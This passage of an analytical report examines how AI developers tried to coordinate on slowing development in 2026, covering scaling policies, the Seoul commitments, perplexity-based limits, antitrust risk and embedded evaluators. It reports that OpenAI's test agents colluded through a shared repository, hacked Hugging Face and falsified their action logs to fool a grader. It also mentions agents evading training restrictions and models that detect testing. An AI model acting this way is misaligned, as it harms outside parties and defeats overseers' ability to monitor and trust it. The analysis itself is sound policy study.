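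Anthropic gave up the pledge because it expected that keeping it would put the company at too great a disadvantage to its rivals, but it also concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". In the terms that Roussel and colleagues use for states, Anthropic has moved from acting as if it were in Safe Harmony, where it would pause regardless of its rivals, to acting more as if it were in Trust.

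### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic now makes three promises that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is about to | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety case | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
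| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The two promises to delay apply only once a model is "highly capable." A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

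Neither covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and its competitors would not all have strong safeguards. In the three-company example, A's breach alone would release B from a promise like Anthropic's, even if C remained careful. If B had promised to match the majority of its rivals, or the most careful of them, a single breach would not release it. Uncertainty about its competitors also releases Anthropic, because it has to delay only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about them.

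The policy also covers decisions to go ahead on the grounds that other companies' systems are dangerous anyway. If Anthropic relies on that argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish how it compares with its competitors, what the benefits of continuing are, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, must approve the decision. These requirements make the argument harder to use, but they set no minimum level of safety.

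Cooperation could make some safeguards less demanding. Anthropic wants developers of the most powerful models to protect them against the strongest attackers that are not part of a credible industry-wide safety scheme. Companies inside such a scheme would not have to treat each other as threats. Anthropic has also raised the idea of a joint pause. According to Fudan University, this would require frontier developers in several countries to stop at the same time, with effective ways to check that they had.

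### Did Anthropic break its word?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. He asked why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic could not. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the earlier policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus was tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. One of Anthropic's board members also used the image of being tied to the mast to describe what the new policy avoids.

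The post's author replied that a company's safety practices can influence governments without being ironclad. He had hoped that governments willing to regulate would treat these practices as a minimum, and that the practices would be better than nothing if governments did little. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund accept that honesty about the company's constraints is better than a promise it would not keep, but they warn that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

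The defenders are right that a promise nobody expects the company to keep does little for safety. But Anthropic's staff had encouraged people to rely on this one, and withdrawing it makes the promises that replaced it harder to rely on. This loss of trust is harmful if the companies are in an assurance game.

Companies can evidently still pause training briefly when their own systems misbehave, so the headline of the newsletter Transformer's report, *The end of voluntary pauses*, proved premature. By September, Anthropic had paused some of its training to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments it uses for testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in one kind of training after its AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. Neither case shows whether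 a company would stop for months while a rival caught up.

### Permission to lower safeguards

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

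Suppose that company A's safeguards stop 90 of every 100 attempts to get help with a weapon and company B's stop 99. Most determined attackers will use A's system, so B might do little extra harm by lowering its own figure to 95. But if A later falls to 80, B can use the same argument to justify falling to 85. Staying above the weakest rival slows this decline but doesn't stop it, so stopping it depends mostly on the limit on added risk.

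The argument is also much weaker for loss of control, because one company's careless system does not make another's less dangerous. If each careless company has an independent 5 per cent chance per year of causing such a disaster, the yearly risk is 5 per cent with one careless company and about 14 per cent with three.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a broader exception. Google DeepMind argues that some safeguards do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them, and says its own use of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The clause is a poor deterrent because rivals can see that Google DeepMind might respond to a breach, but not what would count as one or how far the response would go.

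### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to define thresholds beyond which the risk from its models would be intolerable, and to explain how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The commitments make no exception for what rivals do. They cover companies from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East, a wider reach than any single policy could have.

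The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. A signatory can therefore technically comply by choosing thresholds that its models are unlikely to cross.

The companies also agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Several of the largest did so, but some were late or published nothing. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI released a draft in time for the summit and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitment to openness, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its promises.

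The Seoul commitments ask companies to publish a framework and not to build a model whose risks they cannot control. The second promise is harder to keep. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its scaling policy helped to satisfy the commitments, but in its newer policy it says it cannot commit on its own to the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. That is difficult to reconcile with the second promise. Anthropic could argue that it still sets its own thresholds under the Seoul text, but that would mainly show how little the text requires.

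### Sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum

Companies can also cooperate in ways that hardly slow them down. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and new capabilities that could be dangerous.

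A company that finds a way around its own model's safeguards loses little by warning other companies, whose models may have the same flaw. In Askell and colleagues' terms, its exposure is low. It also benefits if the others share what they find, and no company has to delay a product or trust a rival to hold back.

Sharing information about new capabilities is riskier. Rivals may learn of a danger, but they may also learn how close the race is, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this knowledge can lead close competitors to take fewer precautions.

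Outsiders can see little of how companies use the arrangement because the warnings are confidential. Anthropic has disclosed one modest use of the Forum. It says conversations there with other companies were among the sources that helped it decide which dangerous capabilities to prioritise.

If companies make more promises like Anthropic's to match careful competitors, they will need good evidence about each other's safeguards, which could make the Forum more useful. But a company that has secretly weakened its safeguards has no reason to tell its rivals, so companies would also need checks by independent auditors.

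## The 2026 attempt by AI companies to slow down together

In 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies said publicly that their industry should slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed some of their work. By the end of November the companies still had no shared limit on how fast or how far they would develop AI, although a lawsuit accused them of illegally agreeing to slow down.

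Anthropic and OpenAI had been discussing the idea since before the summer. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic said in June that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or briefly pause AI development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments should decide the rules, not companies acting alone.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. It ran many copies of the model as agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, in environments that were supposed to be isolated. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* describes how the agents communicated through a software repository that their environments shared, then worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents also altered the records of their actions to try to fool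 the automated grader.

METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. It concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the grader worked, whereas The American Conservative reported that they were looking for the answers to the test.

The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage, but OpenAI's test harmed a company that had no part in it. This was a small example of the spillover that the argument for cooperation relies on. Anthropic's Dario Amodei later wrote that similar but milder incidents had happened at other developers, including his own. He feared that within six to twelve months an equally disobedient but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gave no calculation to support this.

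### The employees' letter

On 28 July, employees of the frontier developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. According to The AI Daily Brief, they asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development deliberately. Amodei signed, as did several chief scientists and company co-founders. The letter had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and by then both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

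Critics asked why people worried about their own work needed the government to stop them. An employee who thinks the race is a prisoner's dilemma can consistently answer that a company that stops alone loses ground without making the others safer. That answer is less convincing from a chief executive, who can at least slow one company down and see what its rivals do.

Signing the letter required little sacrifice once employers had endorsed it, so the signatures are weak evidence of how much anyone would give up. The letter may still have mattered if the companies are in an assurance game, because each could see from it that many people inside the others also wanted restraint.

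### Amodei's three steps and the first replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for pacing, or slowing but not halting the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. One of his two reasons was the Hugging Face attack. The other was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

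Amodei had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because he did not know what anyone would have done with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers could have learned little from them about how more capable systems go wrong. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models. He believes developers could greatly reduce the danger if slowing down gained them even a year or two and they spent it on alignment (making AI behave as people intend).

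He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Every frontier developer lets in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

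The second step includes the agreement between rival companies. Amodei warned that some useful forms of that agreement would be legally difficult and need government support.

The replies came the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer formerly called xAI, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed an hour and a half later that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working out. Musk's reply was the most surprising because he had pointedly stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown.

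Agreeing with an essay commits a company to almost nothing, and Berkowitz noted that the companies had yet to show they meant the same thing by "slow". They also lacked the governments' help, because President Trump and the Chinese government both rejected the call to slow down. Amodei himself had written that democratic countries could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them.

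David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the plan was either an election stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. His dare is a reasonable test of the companies' sincerity but a poor test of whether pacing needs an agreement, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma might sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first.

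### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in August. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. The company says it did this after more of its agents had got round restrictions during training. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the September pause as having a "real competitive cost". Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the company halted a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to securing its systems.

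OpenAI did not make either pause conditional on what its rivals did. It had seen its own systems misbehave and could expect to be harmed if they misbehaved more seriously, so it had a selfish reason to pause. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, OpenAI briefly acted as if it were in Safe Harmony. It is easier for a company to act on a danger it has just seen in its own systems than on one it has only forecast.

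The public knows about the pauses mainly from OpenAI. Outsiders, including rivals, could see when the company released products but not which training runs it had stopped. OpenAI later complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

### A shared limit on capability

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that all developers should track how well their models predict text, as a way to compare developers. He then proposed common limits, based on this and other measures, that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Altman backed him, calling the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits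 tied to model intelligence metric*.

A language model reads a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of N tokens, if the model gave the i-th actual token a probability of pᵢ,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

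Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, and lower scores are better. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69)/3, or 0.92, and the perplexity is 2.5. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's log-perplexity figures and the abilities that went with them. If they use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to these average probabilities (geometric means) for the correct token:

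| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Pachocki expects more but does not know what |

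The models' predictions improved little compared with how much their abilities changed. Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance that these abilities would appear at these scores, so he wants a limit set before developers know what models beyond it could do. He thinks AI could help produce many basic advances in training as soon as 2027, too quickly for safety research to keep up.

His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the method in which researchers read the reasoning a model writes as it works. Brockman expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

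A limit of this kind would affect the leader first. If the limit were 0.70, a company at 0.71 would have to stop almost at once, while a rival at 0.76 could keep going until it had nearly caught up. The leader would lose much of its lead. It might accept this if it feared the consequences of passing the limit, or if it expected to reach the safety milestone first. A rule that slowed every company by the same proportion would preserve more of the lead, but would give the companies behind less reason to sign.

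### What perplexity leaves out

Mint's *Explained* repeats four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure that Pachocki concedes. Developers train and test their models on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, and as models approach it, smaller improvements will mean larger gains in intelligence. Training a model to reason step by step makes it much more capable without improving its perplexity.

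The last weakness is the most serious for an agreement, because a company could stay within the limit and keep making its model more capable by other means, as the superpowers did with their missiles under SALT. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could cover this, but the companies would have to agree on those measurements too.

The score also depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each model's logarithms add up to 100. If one divides the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 145, their scores are 0.80 and 0.69. The second would appear to have reached Pachocki's next danger zone although it predicts no better. Dividing by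 the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, provided both models are tested on the same passage.

OpenAI's published scores were measured on its own internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce them, and rivals cannot test their models on the same data. An independent body could partly solve this problem by testing every company's models on a secret set of texts, but a company could still hide a model from the testers.

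Other researchers were divided. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers warned that a good perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate, and that Microsoft's AI chief said different developers' scores are not directly comparable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to counting computing power. Much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently, which a cap on computing power alone would not limit.

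Publishing the scores was a small concession, because it showed rivals how far OpenAI had got. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that such knowledge can make a close race more dangerous, but an agreement would require it. Pachocki decided that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the commercial disadvantage.

International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) lists questions the proposal leaves open, including how to define and measure the milestone and who would verify that a company had reached it. Pachocki also did not set a first limit or a date. Without these details, the agreement would not commit companies to anything specific, and they could not be sure that others were keeping it.

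### The statements of 30 November

On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a longer plan, within hours of each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He still considered stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI offers great benefits, and he believed companies could build it safely.

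Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the first of these reasons applies to a pause that leaves China out. He wants Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. The answer would show whether only the lack of an agreement stops Amodei from supporting a halt.

Amodei also described a way for companies to influence each other without an agreement, which he calls a race to the top. When people choose a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says a few such messages usually make those companies much more interested in the practice. This pressure can spread practices that companies mind less than losing good researchers. It is unlikely to persuade a company to give up its lead, and Amodei admits that it works best for a company in front, whose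 own progress also speeds up the field.

Altman and Brockman proposed two principles for the industry. The first is to limit how far AI can exceed human intelligence, with limits that could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold. Altman wrote in a post, printed in full in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that AI far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it and surrender that control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same.

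According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the plans differ mainly in who decides. OpenAI's plan relies on standards the companies agree among themselves and gives governments no specific role. Amodei wants a law because he does not think anyone should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. A voluntary agreement might be enough if the companies are in an assurance game and can check on each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would also need penalties, which a law can provide more reliably than a voluntary agreement.

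### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed its next frontier model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and could be extended if the company was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve its own security and the model's alignment, and was not responding to a particular incident. Smaller research work continued during the delay.

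Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse. When a new model advanced the frontier, Anthropic did not use it for research on future models during the first 14 days, except for safety work.

Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and between about a tenth and a quarter of the lead over China.

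The delay looks smaller when compared with the speed of Anthropic's research. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, a company could stop completely for six weeks, which Anthropic did not do, and still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in about 92 weeks at the old speed.

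Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training begins. However, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, Anthropic had already told investors that it had delayed a new model by more than a month to protect it from theft. The post accepts that the company probably did postpone something, since false statements in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

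The prospectus also shows that the delay predated 30 November, and it suggests a commercial motive, because a stolen model would hurt Anthropic's business as well as public safety. Meanwhile, the company released new versions of its models on 22 September and 9 November. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay because, according to Tech Trenches, index funds had to buy the shares that day.

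A separate decision may have set Anthropic back more. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

The acts and proposals differ in what they asked of rivals and how far outsiders could check them:

| Act or proposal | Depends on rivals? | Could outsiders confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in August and September | No | Little beyond OpenAI's own account |
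| Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks | No | Partly, through its prospectus, but not the dates |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | Not the public, though an evaluator inside the company might |
| OpenAI's limit on capability | Yes | Only with a common test and access to every model |

So far, the companies have held back separately, not together, each for weeks at a time and largely for its own reasons. These delays are evidence against the idea that a developer can never hold back unless its rivals do too. They provide little evidence about restraint lasting a year or two. Amodei thinks restraint of that length would greatly reduce the danger, but it would also erase any lead that American companies have over each other.

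Not every company that welcomed pacing visibly slowed down. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out. Release dates are a poor guide to the speed of research because companies finish training a model some time before they release it, but rivals have little other evidence of whether Google is slowing down.

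### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. They judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. If AI companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, a customer could argue that they were limiting output. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

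The law also covers agreements to hold back a technology. In 1969 the US Department of Justice accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce air pollution. The carmakers settled the case without admitting guilt.

A good motive is a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so defendants could not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful. The case for pacing closely resembles the engineers' argument, because it starts from the claim that competition makes AI dangerous.

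Antitrust law does not stop a company from slowing down on its own, even if others later do the same. Competitors may also generally lobby together for a law that would restrict them, which protects much of the employees' letter and of Amodei's campaign for legislation. Courts weigh the effects of safety standards that competitors write together, and often accept them. A standard for how to test a model is easier to defend than one for when to stop improving it.

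Conditional cooperation is legally the hardest kind. A company that pauses alone runs little antitrust risk, but offering to pause if rivals do comes close to proposing an agreement. The Federal Trade Commission has treated such a proposal as unlawful even when nobody accepted it. In 2006 it acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, for using an investor call to signal to its only rival that the two should stop competing on price.

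Amodei therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for "certain kinds of safety conversations", as The American Conservative quotes him. A waiver limited to conversations would let companies compare dangers and work out standards, but it might not let them agree to stop at a particular level of capability, which OpenAI's proposal requires. A law that set the limit would avoid this problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its rivals. Amodei considers regulation the most effective way to pace AI partly because it also binds companies that are unwilling to cooperate.

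A class action filed on 18 September, six days after his essay, tests the existing law. KGTV's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, which may harm people who pay for their services. The theory is presumably that subscribers would pay the same for products that improve more slowly.

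To win under the Sherman Act, the plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement. Four public endorsements in nine hours look coordinated, but executives can reach the same opinion separately, especially after an alarming incident they have all read about. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused at different times and gave different reasons, which favours the defendants.

Public statements can still help a suit survive a motion to dismiss. In 2016 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit in which passengers accused the four largest American airlines of colluding to limit the number of seats. The passengers relied partly on executives' public praise for "capacity discipline". Two of the airlines later settled. Even a weak suit can therefore make companies more careful about what they say to each other, which would leave each less sure of what the others are doing.

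### The charge that pacing protects incumbents

Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture before. In October 2025 he said one of its founders, Jack Clark, was using fear to win favourable rules. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) replied that Clark and Amodei seemed to mean what they said, and that the two sides really disagreed about the technology.

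Sincere people can also propose rules that suit them. The American Conservative argues that costly regulation would keep out newcomers, which cannot afford the lawyers and testing that established companies can. It also calls an agreement to slow down a cartel, because AI companies could cut the enormous sums they spend trying to stay ahead of each other without fear of losing their place.

Companies would save money by slowing down together, but escaping a prisoner's dilemma always benefits the players. It also matters whether the public gains, as when companies stop polluting, or loses, as when they fix prices. An agreement that let companies cut their research budgets without making their systems safer would be hard to distinguish from a cartel. Amodei partly recognises this when he writes that pacing is worthwhile only if companies use the time for safety work.

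Small companies might not bear the heaviest burden. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would exempt most start-ups, and a limit on capability would hold back the leaders while others caught up. But start-ups dispute that such exemptions would spare them compliance work, according to a Lawfare analysis of one of Amodei's earlier proposals. A young company that wants to reach the frontier would also become subject to the rules just as it began to threaten the leaders. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, thinks companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. He also says that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who could switch it off.

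The effect on open models, which anyone can download and run, may matter more. The American Conservative suspects that open models are the real target, because they are cheap and compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. It also points out that Hugging Face could not use Anthropic's models to analyse the July attack, because their safeguards blocked questions about cybersecurity, so Hugging Face used GLM, an open Chinese model, instead. Rules that made open models scarcer could therefore weaken some defenders, but they could also keep capable models without safeguards away from attackers. One incident is not enough evidence to tell which effect is larger.

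In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also thinks that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Sacks. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry design its own rules. He wants the government to enforce the law more aggressively and hold companies responsible for the harm they cause. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

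Altman put off OpenAI's stock market listing, saying the company had too much safety work to do. The American Conservative suggested that OpenAI's losses were part of the real reason. When critics read both listing and not listing as signs of self-interest, we can't learn much about motives from either decision.

The content of the proposals is better evidence. Amodei opposes using a federal law to stop states from passing stricter ones, and he says that obeying the rules should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for both that federal law and immunity from such lawsuits. But, as Karpf says, Anthropic would gain from rules that made its rivals adopt practices it already follows.

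Both companies have partly answered Sacks's dare. They held back before any law required it, which they would not have needed to do if they only wanted favourable regulation. But they chose how long to hold back and what to keep doing in the meantime, and they can start again whenever they decide they are ready.

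## The White House accord, outside evaluators and the move to law

In 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could check whether the other was holding back. A company that wants its rivals to believe in its restraint can make a public promise, let outsiders check on it, or support a law that would punish it for defecting. Between September and December, American developers tried public promises and outside checks, and Amodei asked Congress for such a law.

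### A two-page promise

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and that day he ordered federal agencies to do the same. Mascellino (2026) lists the executives in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*: Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia.

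The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. This covers cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and the company must ensure that its models do not hack other systems.
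- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet and develop safety standards together. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no legal force, though its text leaves open that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

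None of the four layers requires a company to slow down. The accord therefore requires little beyond what a careful company would do anyway, which makes it shallow in the sense that Downs and colleagues use for treaties. Because the accord is easy to comply with, rivals learn little about a company from its compliance.

The external auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so lax controls could pass if they work as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so one company's clean audit is hard to compare with another's. The reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to share them with the public or the other signatories.

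The Standard reports that administration officials met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. These deadlines make the promise easier to check, because outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor, though they can't see whether the auditor has found anything or whether the minimum standards are any good.

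### Why evaluators want to work inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually examined a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do harm while its developer is still testing it or using it internally, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which testers can't learn from the model alone. And some models can tell when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests may be misleading. Apollo Research wants to work as an embedded evaluator itself, but the Hugging Face attack is good evidence that models can do harm before release.

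An embedded evaluator, with access like an employee's, could detect breaches sooner. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, cutting the detection lag from four rounds to one lowers the discount factor needed to sustain restraint from 0.84 to 0.50. But this helps rivals only if the evaluator looks for the relevant breach and can publish its findings without a long delay.

### METR at Anthropic

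Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR researchers have company computers, office space and the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The researchers may not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

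METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can demand that METR remove information in a few narrow, predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified. These terms took some negotiating, and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

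Anthropic gives its other evaluators less information. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators on a middle tier receive more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

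### Four assessors at OpenAI

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also take in independent evaluators with employee-level access, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe their tasks:

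| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and probably test its monitoring |
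| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

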